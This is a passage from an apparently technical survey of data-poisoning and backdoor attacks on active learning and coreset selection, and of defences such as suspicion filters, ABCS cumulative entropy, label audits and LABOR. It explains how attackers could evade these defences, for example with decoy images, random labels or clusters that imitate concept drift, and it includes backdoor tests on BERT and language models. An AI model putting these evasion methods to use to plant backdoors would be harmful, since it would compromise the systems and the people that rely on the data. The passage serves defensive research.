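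A backdoor attacker has it even easier, because his samples do their damage through the trigger and don't need low expected utility. He could take a picture that would help the model, add a faint trigger and put it in the pool. A learner ranking by expected utility would then have no reason to rank the picture low, and the learner's rule would no longer conflict with the attacker's. *Adversarial Learning* tested only an attack on overall accuracy.

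Mixing criteria also achieves little when they rank the same samples highly. Zhi and colleagues' poisoned images ranked high under both entropy and least confidence, so switching between the two would not have kept them out.

Less obvious overlaps between criteria can be just as bad. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a 2019 review that David Miller and Kesidis co-wrote, recommends drawing at random from several criteria, including "most outlying sample". That could backfire against Müller and Böttinger's attack, because images with all-zero feature vectors would probably rank high as both outliers and uncertain samples.

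The same review reports similarly disappointing results for randomised classifiers. To stop attackers from learning a support vector machine by querying it, researchers added random noise to its weights. On some datasets, this cut the success rate of later attacks only from 80% to 65%. The noisy versions all had to stay accurate, so they gave mostly the same answers, and an attacker could learn from any of them.

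Random selection is the one partner in a mixture that an attacker cannot design for. He can improve his chances only by adding more samples. Suppose the learner has B labels to spend, selects at random with probability p, and poisoned samples never make up more than a share ε of the pool. Then the expected number of poisoned samples it selects is at most

(1 − p)B + pεB

This holds even if the attacker knows the mixture exactly, as long as he must submit his samples before the learner draws the criterion for that round. With 20 labels, p = 0.75 and at most 20 planted samples in a pool of 191, the limit is about 6.6. If expected utility replaces random selection, there is no comparable limit, and an attacker who could top both rankings would get a planted sample selected in all 20 rounds. The mixture with random selection is therefore better against an adaptive attacker, although it has no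 published results and the learner gains less from labelling randomly chosen samples.

This limit could have helped in Müller and Böttinger's experiment on STL-10. If the learner with the one-layer head had chosen 375 of its 500 samples at random, it would have labelled about 330 clean images instead of none.

### Random criteria and secret models

When the learner picks its selection criterion at random, an attacker who can compute every ranking still does not know which one the learner will use next. Hiding the model that computes the scores is a different defence, because it stops the attacker from computing any ranking accurately, even if he knows that the learner always uses entropy.

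Zhi and colleagues' images failed to transfer between models, which supports secrecy. This isn't evidence for mixing criteria, because those tests changed the model, not the criterion. The evidence for mixing is that the images were selected less often under margin sampling, although still about four times as often as under random selection.

It is not clear how long a model can stay secret. *Adversarial Learning* argues that outsiders rarely know a classifier exactly, and that an attacker would have to probe it again after every round of active learning to keep up. The number of probes grows with the number of features, so an attack that is easy on two-dimensional data may be impractical on images. The 2019 review, however, repeats the common warning that security by obscurity is unreliable, and accepts that an attacker may come to know the whole classifier.

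A stolen copy of the model might not be enough, though. Researchers have closely imitated commercial classifiers with around ten thousand queries, but a copy that gives the same answers as the original can still have low confidence on different images. The Double-Cross attack of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues avoids this problem by querying the target model directly.

A defender could train a new scoring model from fresh random starting values after the pool closes. Even an attacker who knew the code, the data and the selection criterion could not tune his images to the right parameters, because they would not exist when he submitted them. The transfer results suggest that this might work, since changing only the random starting values removed the attacker's advantage. However, the defender would have to train from scratch every round, and the labels might be less useful, because the images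 that confuse the scoring model may not be the ones that confuse the model in service. Nobody seems to have tried this as a defence.

Zhi and colleagues suggested randomising or combining criteria but did not test the idea, and nobody seems to have tested it on a deep network since. One obstacle is that expected utility requires retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label. In the 2017 experiments, choosing one sample took about 380 small retrainings. With a pool of 10,000 images in ten classes, it would take 100,000 retrainings of a deep network. Anyone repeating the experiment at that scale would have to approximate expected utility or use random selection instead.

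Anyone testing this on deep networks would also have to decide how often to draw the criterion, because these learners usually select images in batches. Suppose the learner takes 100 images at a time with p = 0.75. If it draws a criterion for each image, it will choose about 25 of the first batch by uncertainty, and an attacker with well-tuned images could fill most of those places. If it draws once per batch, there is a 75% chance that it won't use uncertainty for the first batch, when the attacker's images are most effective. This helps only if the attacker cannot add newly tuned images in later rounds.

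Replacing the scoring model or hiding the selection criterion would do little against Müller and Böttinger's attacker, who needs to know only the public network. Retraining the head from new starting values would not change the feature vectors of the attacker's images. To keep such images out of the uncertainty rounds, the learner has to examine those vectors, for instance by giving each image a suspicion score before anyone labels it.

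## Can suspect samples be screened out before anyone labels them?

A learner can use a suspicion score s(x) as a hard filter or as a penalty. A hard filter drops every sample whose score exceeds a threshold τ, and the learner ranks the rest as usual. The penalty introduced earlier, u(x) − λs(x), keeps every sample in the ranking, so the learner can still select a suspect sample if it is informative enough.

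Suppose u is entropy over ten classes, which can't exceed 2.30, and s runs from 0 to 1. A poisoned image has an entropy of 2.2 and a suspicion score of 0.9, while an ordinary image has 1.3 and 0.2. If λ is 1, u − λs is 1.3 for the poisoned image and 1.1 for the ordinary one, so the poisoned image ranks higher. If λ is 2, the values are 0.4 and 0.9, and the ordinary image ranks higher. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would drop the poisoned image whatever its entropy. But it would treat a suspicion score of 0.79 exactly like a score of 0, so an attacker could avoid it by staying just below the threshold. The penalty, by contrast, lowers the ranking score of any image with s above 0.

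*Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (Zong and Huang, 2025) describes a filter with no fixed threshold for pools that contain irrelevant images. To fill a batch of b labels, the learner first takes the kb least suspicious samples and then picks the b most uncertain of those. If k is 1, the candidates exactly fill the batch, so uncertainty has no influence, and if k is very large, the filter removes almost nothing. The method raises or lowers k after each round, depending on how many of the labelled images were relevant.

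### Signals that need no label

Zhi and colleagues suggested anomaly detection as a defence against their attack but did not test it. The matches between signals and attacks below are inferences from how the published attacks work, not test results.

**Distance from known data.** The learner computes the distance from a pool sample's feature vector to the nearest labelled one:

d(x) = min ‖f(x) − f(z)‖, taken over all labelled samples z

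This should flag Müller and Böttinger's images, because clean images almost never produce an all-zero vector. However, it would stop working once the annotator labelled one of them, because the labelled set would then contain that vector and the distance for all the other poisoned images would drop to nearly zero. The defender should therefore measure distance from a fixed set of trusted samples. An attacker could respond by choosing a target vector that is common among real images. Distance is also less likely to catch a faint trigger on a genuine photograph, as in the Double-Cross attack.

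**Local density.** A sample in a sparse region has few others like it. The learner can measure this by the distance to the sample's k-th nearest neighbour in the pool, or it can use the model's energy score:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x))

Here zₖ(x) is the logit for class k, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. In theory, higher energy means a sparser region. Energy contains information that the probabilities lose. Suppose one image has logits of 5, 0 and 0, and another has 0, −5 and −5. Both get a probability of 98.7% for the top class, and every uncertainty score is the same for both. Their energies are about −5.01 and −0.01, because the model has much less evidence for any class in the second image.

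Screening for low-density samples should catch isolated ones. But if density is measured by a sample's neighbours, the screen would miss all of Müller and Böttinger's images, because 500 images with almost the same vector form the densest spot in the pool.

The learner can look for near-duplicates in feature space by counting how many pool samples lie within a small radius of each feature vector. A high count is suspicious if the pictures show different things, such as a bird, a horse and a dog, but not if they look alike, as frames from one video do. The learner could also label only one sample from each cluster, which would leave Müller and Böttinger's attacker with one poisoned label instead of up to 500. The attacker could spread the images over many target vectors, but that would probably weaken the attack, because fewer conflicting labels would share each vector. Images altered one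 at a time, like those of Zhi and colleagues, need not form a cluster and would probably escape this check.

The learner can screen samples by how much models disagree about them. It trains several models from different starting values and compares their entropies for each sample. An image with an entropy of 2.2 on the model in use and an average of 0.9 on the others gets a suspicion score of 1.3, the difference between the two. This should work against Zhi and colleagues' attack, whose images lost their advantage over random selection on any other model. But clean images can also have high entropy on one model and low entropy on another, so the method would flag many of them. Some selection criteria treat disagreement as a reason to label a sample. The method should miss Müller and Böttinger's attack when all the models share one public feature network.

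**Data provenance.** Records of who supplied each sample, and when, allow a check that doesn't depend on the image. In the earlier example of least-confidence selection, 50 poisoned images made up 0.5% of the pool but about 48% of the first 100 labels. If they all came from one account, that account would be over-represented among those labels by a factor of almost 100. Editing the images wouldn't change this, but the attacker can use many accounts. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, warn that poisoned samples from several sources may be harder to detect. Time stamps can also help identify a trusted set of samples that predates any attack. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* treats the case without such records as the harder one.

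Since each signal misses some attacks, a defender might want to use all five. If each wrongly flags 5% of clean samples and their errors are independent, dropping every sample flagged by at least one signal would remove about 23% of the clean samples. Requiring all five to agree would remove almost no clean samples, but it would let through any attack that even one signal misses.

### New data also looks suspicious

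Images of a class the model has never seen may be what the learner needs, but they lie far from the labelled data, often in a sparse region. Zong and Huang distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is high for unfamiliar samples and falls after training on them, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is high for samples that are ambiguous between known classes. Both are good reasons to ask for a label in an ordinary pool, but a filter based on distance or density discards the unfamiliar samples and keeps the ambiguous ones.

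Such a filter can also stop the model from ever learning a new class, because until someone labels samples from that class, they stay far from the labelled data and the filter keeps rejecting them. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, describe the same trade-off for samples that arrive with labels. Their rule rejects a sample if the model gives its label a probability below a threshold. In a small test on handwritten digits, an attack raised the confusion between 6 and 9 from 12% to 25%, and a threshold of 0.1 removed the effect. They warn that a higher threshold makes it harder for the model to follow natural changes in the data. A rejected sample leaves the model unchanged, so the rule will probably reject the next one like it too.

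The conflict is especially sharp in Zhi and colleagues' setting, where every image in the pool is corrupted and the model gets it wrong. A filter that measured distance from the original training data might flag most of the pool. Comparing the images with one another may not help much, because the attacker's alterations resemble the corruptions in the unpoisoned images.

With some selection criteria, the suspicion score and the measure of informativeness are the same number. Core-set selection, a method for choosing a varied batch, can be run by repeatedly picking the sample farthest from everything already labelled. That is the sample with the largest d(x), so a planted outlier goes straight to the top. Subtracting a distance penalty gives

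d(x) − λd(x) = (1 − λ)d(x)

The ranking doesn't change if λ is below 1, and if λ is above 1 the learner picks the most familiar samples first, which defeats the purpose of the criterion. A defender who selects this way needs a suspicion signal that doesn't rely on distance, such as provenance. The attacker would have to plant outliers in different directions, because once the learner picks one, the others near it are no longer far from the labelled set.

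### Open-set active learning

The best evidence that screening a pool can work comes from open-set active learning, which deals with pools containing classes the project doesn't need. For example, a project that needs pictures of 20 kinds of object may have a pool showing 100 kinds. Ordinary selection criteria often pick the irrelevant pictures, because the model is unsure about them or because they look new.

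*Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (Lyu and Beksi, 2026) uses a hard filter. One network gives each pool sample an energy score, and the learner drops all samples above a threshold. A second network ranks the rest by entropy plus a small multiple of its own energy score. Lyu and Beksi tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and treated 20 classes as relevant. Without the filter, their method did worse than random selection, but filtering and then ranking by entropy alone did much better than random.

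The ranking step would need to change before anyone used it for security. It adds energy rather than subtracting it as a penalty, so it slightly favours the more unusual samples among those that pass the filter.

Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, report exact figures for a later method that shares two authors with Zong and Huang's. It scores each sample by the highest logit for any relevant class minus the highest logit for any irrelevant class. The learner builds a candidate set from samples with high scores and then chooses the most informative of those. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-100 with 20 relevant classes, after ten rounds of 1,500 labels:

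| Selection method | Accuracy on relevant classes |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 62.25% |
| Core-set | 63.53% |
| Random | 64.45% |
| Zong and Huang | 74.60% |
| Zong and colleagues, selection only | 75.90% |
| Zong and colleagues, full method | 82.20% |

The full method also trains on the images that the annotator has marked as irrelevant. Better selection accounts for about 11 of the 18 points gained over random selection, and this extra training accounts for the rest.

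When the learner selected images by relevance score alone, its 15,000 labels covered 7,934 of the roughly 9,200 images from relevant classes in the pool. Random selection would have found about 2,800 with the same number of labels.

These results don't show that a similar filter would stop an attacker, because a clean-label poisoned sample belongs to a relevant class. A picture of a ship with a faint wave pattern added is still a picture of a ship, so a score designed to keep ships should keep it. Irrelevant images also aren't designed to get past the filter, whereas an attacker can test poisoned images against a copy of it.

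These methods also learn from the annotator, who marks which selected images were irrelevant. An annotator who doesn't notice the trigger won't flag poisoned images this way. Lyu and Beksi's method uses labelled samples of relevant classes to train the filter to give low energy to similar images. A poisoned image that gets through could therefore make the filter more likely to let others through.

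Open-set methods can also tolerate far more unwanted samples than a defence against poisoning can. Zong and colleagues aim for 60% of the newly labelled images to be relevant. With 40 relevant classes, raising that target from 50% to 70% lowered the final accuracy from 68.0% to 66.8%, probably because the safest images taught the model less. *SAMOSA* (2025), another paper on open-set selection, cites earlier work arguing that some samples of unknown classes improve the model. In a defence against poisoning, a 60% target would allow 400 unwanted samples in 1,000 labels, but about 50 were enough for Zhi and colleagues' backdoor on CIFAR-10.

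Zong and colleagues' measure of informativeness might help against Müller and Böttinger's attack. It multiplies how much the predicted probabilities differ from an even spread by how much they differ from complete certainty. The score is therefore zero at both extremes and favours moderately uncertain samples. Müller and Böttinger's images push the prediction towards an even spread, so they should rank near the bottom. An attacker who knew about the score could use unequal numbers of images from each class, which would make the prediction less even.

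### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a pool of 10,000 samples with 50 poisoned ones, it flags 45 poisoned samples and about 498 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged samples are poisoned.

The same filter looks much better when unwanted samples are common. The table compares the whole pool, the first 100 samples selected by least confidence in the earlier example, and an open-set pool in which 80% of the samples are irrelevant.

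| Where the filter is applied | Unwanted samples | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 50 of 10,000 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| First batch selected | 48 of 100 | 43 | 3 | 94% |
| Open-set pool | 8,000 of 10,000 | 7,200 | 100 | 99% |

A defender may therefore do better to rank the pool first and check only the samples that the learner is about to send for labelling. An attack that makes poisoned samples likely to be selected also concentrates them among the samples the defender checks. Zhi and colleagues briefly suggested a similar approach, which was to look for anomalies among the selected samples.

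The 94% figure depends on false alarms being spread evenly over the clean samples, which is optimistic. Unfamiliar samples tend to score high on both uncertainty and suspicion. If the filter wrongly flags half of the clean samples in the first batch, it raises 26 false alarms there and only about 62% of its alarms are right.

The effect on learning could be severe. If all 498 false alarms in the pool fell on the most uncertain clean samples, the filter would remove almost all of the first five batches of 100 that an uncertainty-based learner would otherwise have picked. In a milder case, the filter might flag 30% of the 1,000 most uncertain clean samples and only 2% of the others, and its overall false-alarm rate would still be about 5%. Tests of the filter should therefore report the false-alarm rate among the samples that the learner would probably select.

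Even if a filter catches 90% of poisoned samples, the remaining harm is hard to predict. The filter would leave five poisoned samples in the pool, and uncertainty sampling might select all five, giving a poisoned selection rate of 10%. Random selection gave a similar rate in Zhi and colleagues' experiments. At about that rate, their wave trigger still worked well on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10, so a filter with the same catch rate could be a good defence in one setting and nearly useless in another.

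### Attackers who know about the filter

An adaptive attacker looks for the sample with the highest u(x) among those with s(x) below the threshold. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* notes that attackers have often beaten published defences by targeting them directly. It also argues that an attacker is less likely to know everything about a detector than about the classifier it protects.

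A filter can be useful even if the attacker gets past it, because he may have to weaken his samples to do so. The same review points out that stronger attacks can be easier to detect. In Zhi and colleagues' main test, searching for altered versions of the poisoned samples that the model was more uncertain about roughly tripled the poisoned selection rate under entropy sampling. If a filter forced the attacker to give up most of those alterations, he might lose much of that gain.

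Several planted samples can also make one another look normal. Suppose the filter flags any sample whose tenth-nearest neighbour is far away. A group of 11 similar samples passes, because each one has ten neighbours close by. If the defender uses the hundredth-nearest neighbour instead, the attacker needs 101 samples, but the filter will also reject any genuine new class with fewer than 101 samples in the pool. The attacker must leave space between the samples, or a check for near-duplicates will find them.

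Korycki and Krawczyk studied this kind of coordinated poisoning in data streams, where samples arrive continuously. The data in a stream can change over time, which is called concept drift. Drift detectors, which malware classifiers also use, signal when such changes mean the model needs retraining. An attacker can imitate drift by planting a group of samples that looks like a new development. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that outlier and novelty detection will miss the group because its members form a coherent cluster. The drift detector can then raise a false alarm that causes the system to retrain on the attacker's data.

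Korycki and Krawczyk tested two attacks on 12 streams of one million to almost ten million samples. One attack gave false labels to 5% to 25% of the samples, chosen at random. The other inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 samples each. On a stream of one million samples, the largest group attack used 25,000 samples, a tenth as many as the largest false-label attack. Yet on every stream, all five existing drift detectors got lower robustness scores under the group attack than under the false-label attack. On one artificial stream, their scores fell from between 0.43 and 0.51 to between 0.20 and 0.27. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, designed to resist poisoning, fell from 0.72 to 0.63.

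The scores need careful interpretation because the paper's formula defines a loss of accuracy, yet the paper treats higher values as better. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about screening unlabelled pools, because all the detectors tested depend on labels. The existing ones mostly track the classifier's errors, and the new one reconstructs each sample's label as well as its features.

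An attacker may also try to make a filter reject legitimate samples. Lyu and Beksi's filter learns partly from the 5% of pool samples with the highest energy, which it treats as irrelevant without anyone labelling them. An attacker could plant strange variations on a genuine class to try to teach the filter to reject the whole class. These samples would influence the system without being selected or labelled, so active learning would lose its usual security advantage over training on the whole pool.

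Zong and Huang's method has a different weakness. As part of its suspicion score, it links each labelled sample to its K nearest neighbours in the pool, and a pool sample counts as more familiar if many labelled samples of relevant classes link to it. An attacker who planted K close copies of a labelled image could take all of that image's links. The copies would then look familiar, while genuine images nearby would lose support. The attacker would need to know or guess what was in the labelled set.

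An attacker can use decoys to get past a filter that drops a fixed share of the pool. If the filter always removes the 500 most suspicious of 10,000 samples, the attacker can add 500 absurd images to fill the quota, and the more carefully made poisoned samples will pass. A threshold set in advance on trusted data doesn't have this weakness.

### Discarding a sample or sending it to a second reviewer

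Discarding suspect samples uses no labels, but it lets an attacker who can trigger false alarms decide what the model never learns. Sending them to a second reviewer instead can prevent genuine new classes from being discarded. In the example above, however, reviewing every alarm in the pool would take about 543 reviews, more than half of a 1,000-label budget.

Reviewing only the flagged samples that the learner selects would mean about 90 reviews over the whole labelling budget, if false alarms are evenly spread. That rises to about 520 if the filter wrongly flags half of the clean samples selected.

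An attacker can drive up this cost on purpose. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that planted samples waste time and money even when an expert recognises them. A defender could review a fixed number of suspect samples each round, starting with the most suspicious, and discard the rest.

The reviewer also has to judge whether a sample is poisoned, whereas the annotator only judges what it shows. If several people are asked what a clean-label poisoned image shows, they will label it correctly, and their agreement will make the image look more trustworthy when it goes into training. The reviewer needs to know why the filter flagged the sample and to see evidence such as its source, its nearest neighbours or other pool images with the same feature vector.

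Sometimes a defender's best course is to hold back an unfamiliar group of samples until similar ones arrive from unrelated sources. Korycki and Krawczyk expect genuine drift to become more common as a stream continues, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. Waiting would make the model adapt more slowly to real changes, and a patient attacker with many accounts could still supply the similar samples himself.

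## Can selection help when the labels already exist and some are poisoned?

Many projects start from a dataset that someone else has already labelled. The developer must then choose which samples to train on or send for checking. Developers usually select a coreset, a small subset that stands in for the whole dataset, to save computing time, but doing so can also leave out poisoned samples.

Existing labels give the defender evidence that a label-free suspicion score cannot use. If a picture of a truck is labelled "deer", the defender can detect the mismatch. The defender can also train a model on the labelled data and record how quickly it learns each sample. Learning speed matters for clean-label poisoning because the poisoned samples have labels that match their content.

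### Scoring samples by how fast a model learns them

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, ICML 2026) presents ABCS, a method that trains a model on the whole poisoned dataset and keeps the samples the model stays uncertain about for longest. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so the model learns it quickly. If nearly every image with a certain pattern is labelled "airplane", the model soon becomes confident about those images, while ordinary pictures take longer to learn.

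Uncertainty scores from a single epoch (one pass through the training data) separate poisoned and clean samples poorly. Zhao and Wressnegger tried entropy, margin and least confidence on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the samples poisoned. Depending on the epoch, the selected subset contained very few poisoned samples or, more often, many. The problem grew towards the end of training, when poisoned and clean samples differed less in uncertainty.

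Averaging the scores over many epochs preserves the early difference. The average that ABCS uses is called cumulative entropy:

CENT(x) = (1/T) Σₜ (Hₜ(x) − minₜ) / (maxₜ − minₜ)

Here Hₜ(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction for sample x in epoch t, minₜ and maxₜ are the lowest and highest entropies of any sample in that epoch, and T is the number of epochs. Rescaling each epoch's entropies to run from 0 to 1 keeps epochs with large entropies from dominating the average.

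Suppose a poisoned image has rescaled entropies of 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 over four epochs, and a clean one has 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.08. The poisoned image has slightly higher entropy in the last epoch, but its average over all four is 0.20 and the clean image's is 0.52, so ABCS would rank the clean image well ahead. Averaging doesn't work for every score, since selecting by cumulative least confidence still let many poisoned samples through.

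The full method has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** The model trains on everything for 10 epochs. ABCS then sets a threshold, the average entropy of the samples that the model classifies correctly, and the number of samples above it becomes the size of the subset.
2. **Selection.** For 40 more epochs, the model trains on everything, partly unlearns the samples with above-average entropy, and updates each sample's cumulative entropy.
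3. **Final training.** A new model trains from scratch on the samples with the highest cumulative entropy.

To unlearn a sample, ABCS trains the model towards a much less certain answer. With ten classes and the paper's settings, the target probability for the sample's label drops from 100% to 19%, and each other class gets 9%. Most poisoned samples have low entropy, so this step leaves them alone and widens the gap. It helps most against triggers that a model learns slowly, such as WaNet.

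### How much poison remains, and how much harm it does

The main CIFAR-10 tests used eight attacks, each with 2,500 poisoned images among 50,000. ABCS kept 54% to 58% of the dataset, and 0.00% to 0.54% of the images it kept were poisoned. The worst result came from Adaptive Blend, an attack designed to make poisoned samples harder to tell apart from clean ones. ABCS kept about 150 of its 2,500 poisoned images, a poisoned selection rate of roughly 6%. A random subset of the same size would have contained about 1,400.

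Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, and clean accuracy averaged 94.41%. The table compares ABCS with five earlier defences that also work during training. One of them, Harvey, comes from *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025).

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success rate | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 88.63% | 25.58% | 62.35% |
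| DBD | 92.45% | 28.66% | 99.82% |
| CBD | 90.40% | 43.94% | 83.08% |
| V&B | 93.92% | 21.48% | 96.03% |
| Harvey | 93.66% | 15.32% | 75.42% |
| ABCS | 94.38% | 1.84% | 5.71% |

The older methods are less consistent than their averages suggest. Harvey held six of the eight attacks to success rates of about 2% or less, but Adaptive Blend succeeded 75% of the time and another attack 40%. ABCS had no comparable failure in these tests. It also had little effect on accuracy when there was no poison, reaching 94.77% on a clean copy of CIFAR-10, compared with 94.64% for ordinary training.

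ABCS stopped the only clean-label attack tested, keeping none of its poisoned images and holding its success rate to 0.88%. However, that attack altered half the images in the target class, and rarer triggers are harder to filter because the model learns them more slowly. With 1% poison, ABCS could keep a few more poisoned samples, although the attack success rate stayed below 5%. Zhi and colleagues' active-learning attack did substantial damage with 0.5% poison.

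Zhao and Wressnegger also tested ABCS while fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. The attack success rate was 4.9% when the trigger was a rare word and 12.7% when it was a sentence structure. The reported rates for SEEP, a defence built for text, were 7.4% and 10.0% for the same kinds of attack. Accuracy was about 92% with either defence. ABCS works on text to some extent, but this is a small test on a model far simpler than today's chatbots.

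### Why poison can look either hard or easy

In Zhi and colleagues' experiments, selecting high-entropy samples collected 89.4% of the poisoned samples. ABCS also selects high-entropy samples but leaves out nearly all the poisoned ones.

The results differ because the two scoring models were trained and attacked differently. In Zhi and colleagues' attack, the model had never trained on the poisoned images when it first scored them, and the attacker had tuned each image to confuse that model. In ABCS, the model has already trained on thousands of poisoned images with their labels. The attacker had to submit those images before the model existed, so he couldn't tune them to its parameters.

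ABCS therefore depends on the model learning the trigger sooner than ordinary images. This requires enough poisoned samples, with labels consistent enough for the trigger to predict the label. An active learner scoring new samples can't rely on this, so high uncertainty may be a warning sign for those samples.

An attacker can weaken the assumption by giving some poisoned samples random labels. Suppose a model predicts from the trigger alone. If every triggered image is labelled "airplane", the best prediction has zero entropy. If the attacker draws half of the labels at random from ten classes, the best prediction is 55% for "airplane" and 5% for each other class, and the entropy rises to 1.68 nats.

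Zhao and Wressnegger tested such an attacker. The table shows the results for IAB, the attack that gained the most from random labels. Its trigger varies from image to image. The entropy values are calculated as above, not measured.

| Poisoned samples with random labels | Entropy from the trigger alone | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95–100% | 1.2% |
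| 10% | 0.50 | 98.8% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 1.18 | 89.5% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 1.68 | 71.3% | 30.0% |

Random labels weaken the backdoor but help it get past ABCS. In runs with a different trigger, random labels often reversed the entropy gap during the first 30 epochs, making poisoned samples look harder than clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger emphasise the good results at 10%, but an attacker who knew about ABCS would choose 50%.

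In the extreme case, the poisoned images could all share one feature vector, as in Müller and Böttinger's attack. A model that trains only its head can never become confident about such images, so cumulative entropy would probably rank them highest and ABCS would fill the subset with poison. Training the whole network, as Zhao and Wressnegger did, should avoid this, since it also stopped the original attack.

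A defender could run ABCS on the labelled set after active learning has finished, though nobody seems to have tested this combination. In the earlier example of entropy selection, about 45 of the 1,000 newly labelled images were poisoned. That share is close to the 5% in the ABCS tests, but 45 images may be too few for the model to learn the trigger early.

For large language models, *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of entropy. It reports that poisoned samples produce training updates with higher spectral entropy than clean samples do. Spectral entropy describes roughly how evenly an update is spread over different directions, so it can be high even when the model is confident in its answer. A defender using this method therefore can't apply the ABCS rule of keeping high-entropy samples.

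### Auditing labels with a limited budget

Some backdoor attacks change only the labels. One of them, FLIP, picks false labels so that training on ordinary images produces nearly the same model as training on images with a trigger. On CIFAR-10, changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels made a model classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, even though none of the training images contained the trigger.

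*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied how to find such labels. In its tests, the false labels tended to have a high loss, meaning that the trained model gave them a low probability. A defence that treats low loss as the sign of poison would therefore tend to miss them. Cumulative entropy might behave differently, because a model that confidently predicts "truck" for an image labelled "deer" has a high loss but low entropy. ABCS has no reported test against FLIP.

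Dey and Islam's most effective audits compare each image with the average image of each class. They use feature vectors from DINOv2, a public network that its developers trained without labels. The suspicion score is

p(x) = maxₖ f(x)·μₖ − f(x)·μ_y

where f(x) is the feature vector, μₖ is the average vector of class k, and y is the label under suspicion. The score is zero when the image matches its own class best. It rises when another class fits better. Since false labels also distort the averages, one version drops the 20% of samples farthest from each class average and computes the average again.

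Detection depended heavily on which model produced the feature vectors. Dey and Islam measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. In an attack that makes the model mistake dogs for cats, an audit based on each image's nearest neighbours scored 0.546 with vectors from the poisoned model, barely better than guessing. With vectors from DINOv2, it scored 0.967. Vectors from the same type of model as the poisoned one, but trained on correct labels, gave 0.995, so the poisoned model's vectors worked poorly because it had learned the false labels.

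They then let several audits delete up to the same number of images, 2,728 in the dog-to-cat test, and retrained the model on what each one left. With no deletions, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. A model trained on correct labels still mistook 6.1% of the triggered dogs for cats.

| Audit | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neighbours | 0.971 | 56.9% |
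| Disagreement with neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning, a standard label-error finder | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class averages, recomputed after trimming | 0.951 | 25.7% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 23.0% |

The two audits with the lowest AUROC produced the safest models. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but a limited budget covers only the top of it. If an audit ranks 2,728 clean images first and all 1,500 poisoned ones directly after them, its AUROC is a high 0.944, but deleting the first 2,728 images removes no poison.

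Auditing with class averages also requires deleting far fewer images than SPECTRE, an established defence that searches the poisoned model's own features. In the truck-to-deer test, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and reduced the attack success rate to 0.97%. The trimmed class-average audit deleted 2,981 and reduced it to 0.20%, with clean accuracy 1.3 points higher. The audit left an attack success rate of about 24% on the other three pairs of classes that Dey and Islam tested, where some false labels are plausible. For 265 dogs, at least half of the nearest neighbours are cats, but no truck has that many deer among its neighbours.

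All these budgets count deleted images, and nobody checked the images by hand. The same rankings suggest how often a reviewer's checks would find a false label. To find 90% of the false truck-to-deer labels, the trimmed audit flagged 1,419 images, of which 69 were clean, so about 95% of checks would find one. For dogs and cats, it flagged 3,432 images, and only about 39% of checks would. Dey and Islam used the true labels to set the 90% cutoff, which a real defender couldn't do. A reviewer could also correct the labels and keep the images. This task is easier than spotting clean-label poison, because the false labels are visibly wrong.

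An attacker who knows the audit can choose false labels that get low suspicion scores. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat test, the attacker targeted the class-average audit, which caught 28.4% of the false labels with a budget of 5% of the dataset. The neighbour audit caught 45.0%. After retraining, the attack success rate was 24.2% with the class-average audit and 22.2% with the neighbour audit, too close to tell apart in three runs. Choosing labels to evade the audit had already removed most of the attack's success, which was below 30% even without deletions.

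Dey and Islam tested one dataset and one type of victim model, with a single trigger that worked reliably. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier using its features gets 96.3% of the images right. The audit may work much less well on medical scans or factory photographs, where a general-purpose network might not group images by the classes that matter.

### Asking people about clusters instead of samples

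*Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes LABOR, a method that uses a small amount of human checking. LABOR trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and separately sorts the same samples, without using their labels, into as many clusters as there are classes. A person looks at a few samples from each cluster and names the cluster after the majority class among them. LABOR then deletes every sample for which the classifier's prediction differs from the cluster's name.

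A truck with a trigger and the false label "airplane" should still end up among the trucks, while the poisoned classifier calls it an airplane. The person doesn't need to notice the trigger. If a share p of a cluster belongs to its main class, the chance that most of n randomly chosen samples show that class is

P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

With p = 0.8 and n = 15, the chance is 99.6%. Ten clusters would therefore need about 150 checks for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.

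In the CIFAR-10 test with 500 poisoned images, LABOR cut the attack success rate from 99.67% to 11.70%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.01% to 92.70%. LABOR also cut the attack success rate from 99.16% to 10.35% on spoken digits and from 92.59% to 7.83% on film reviews.

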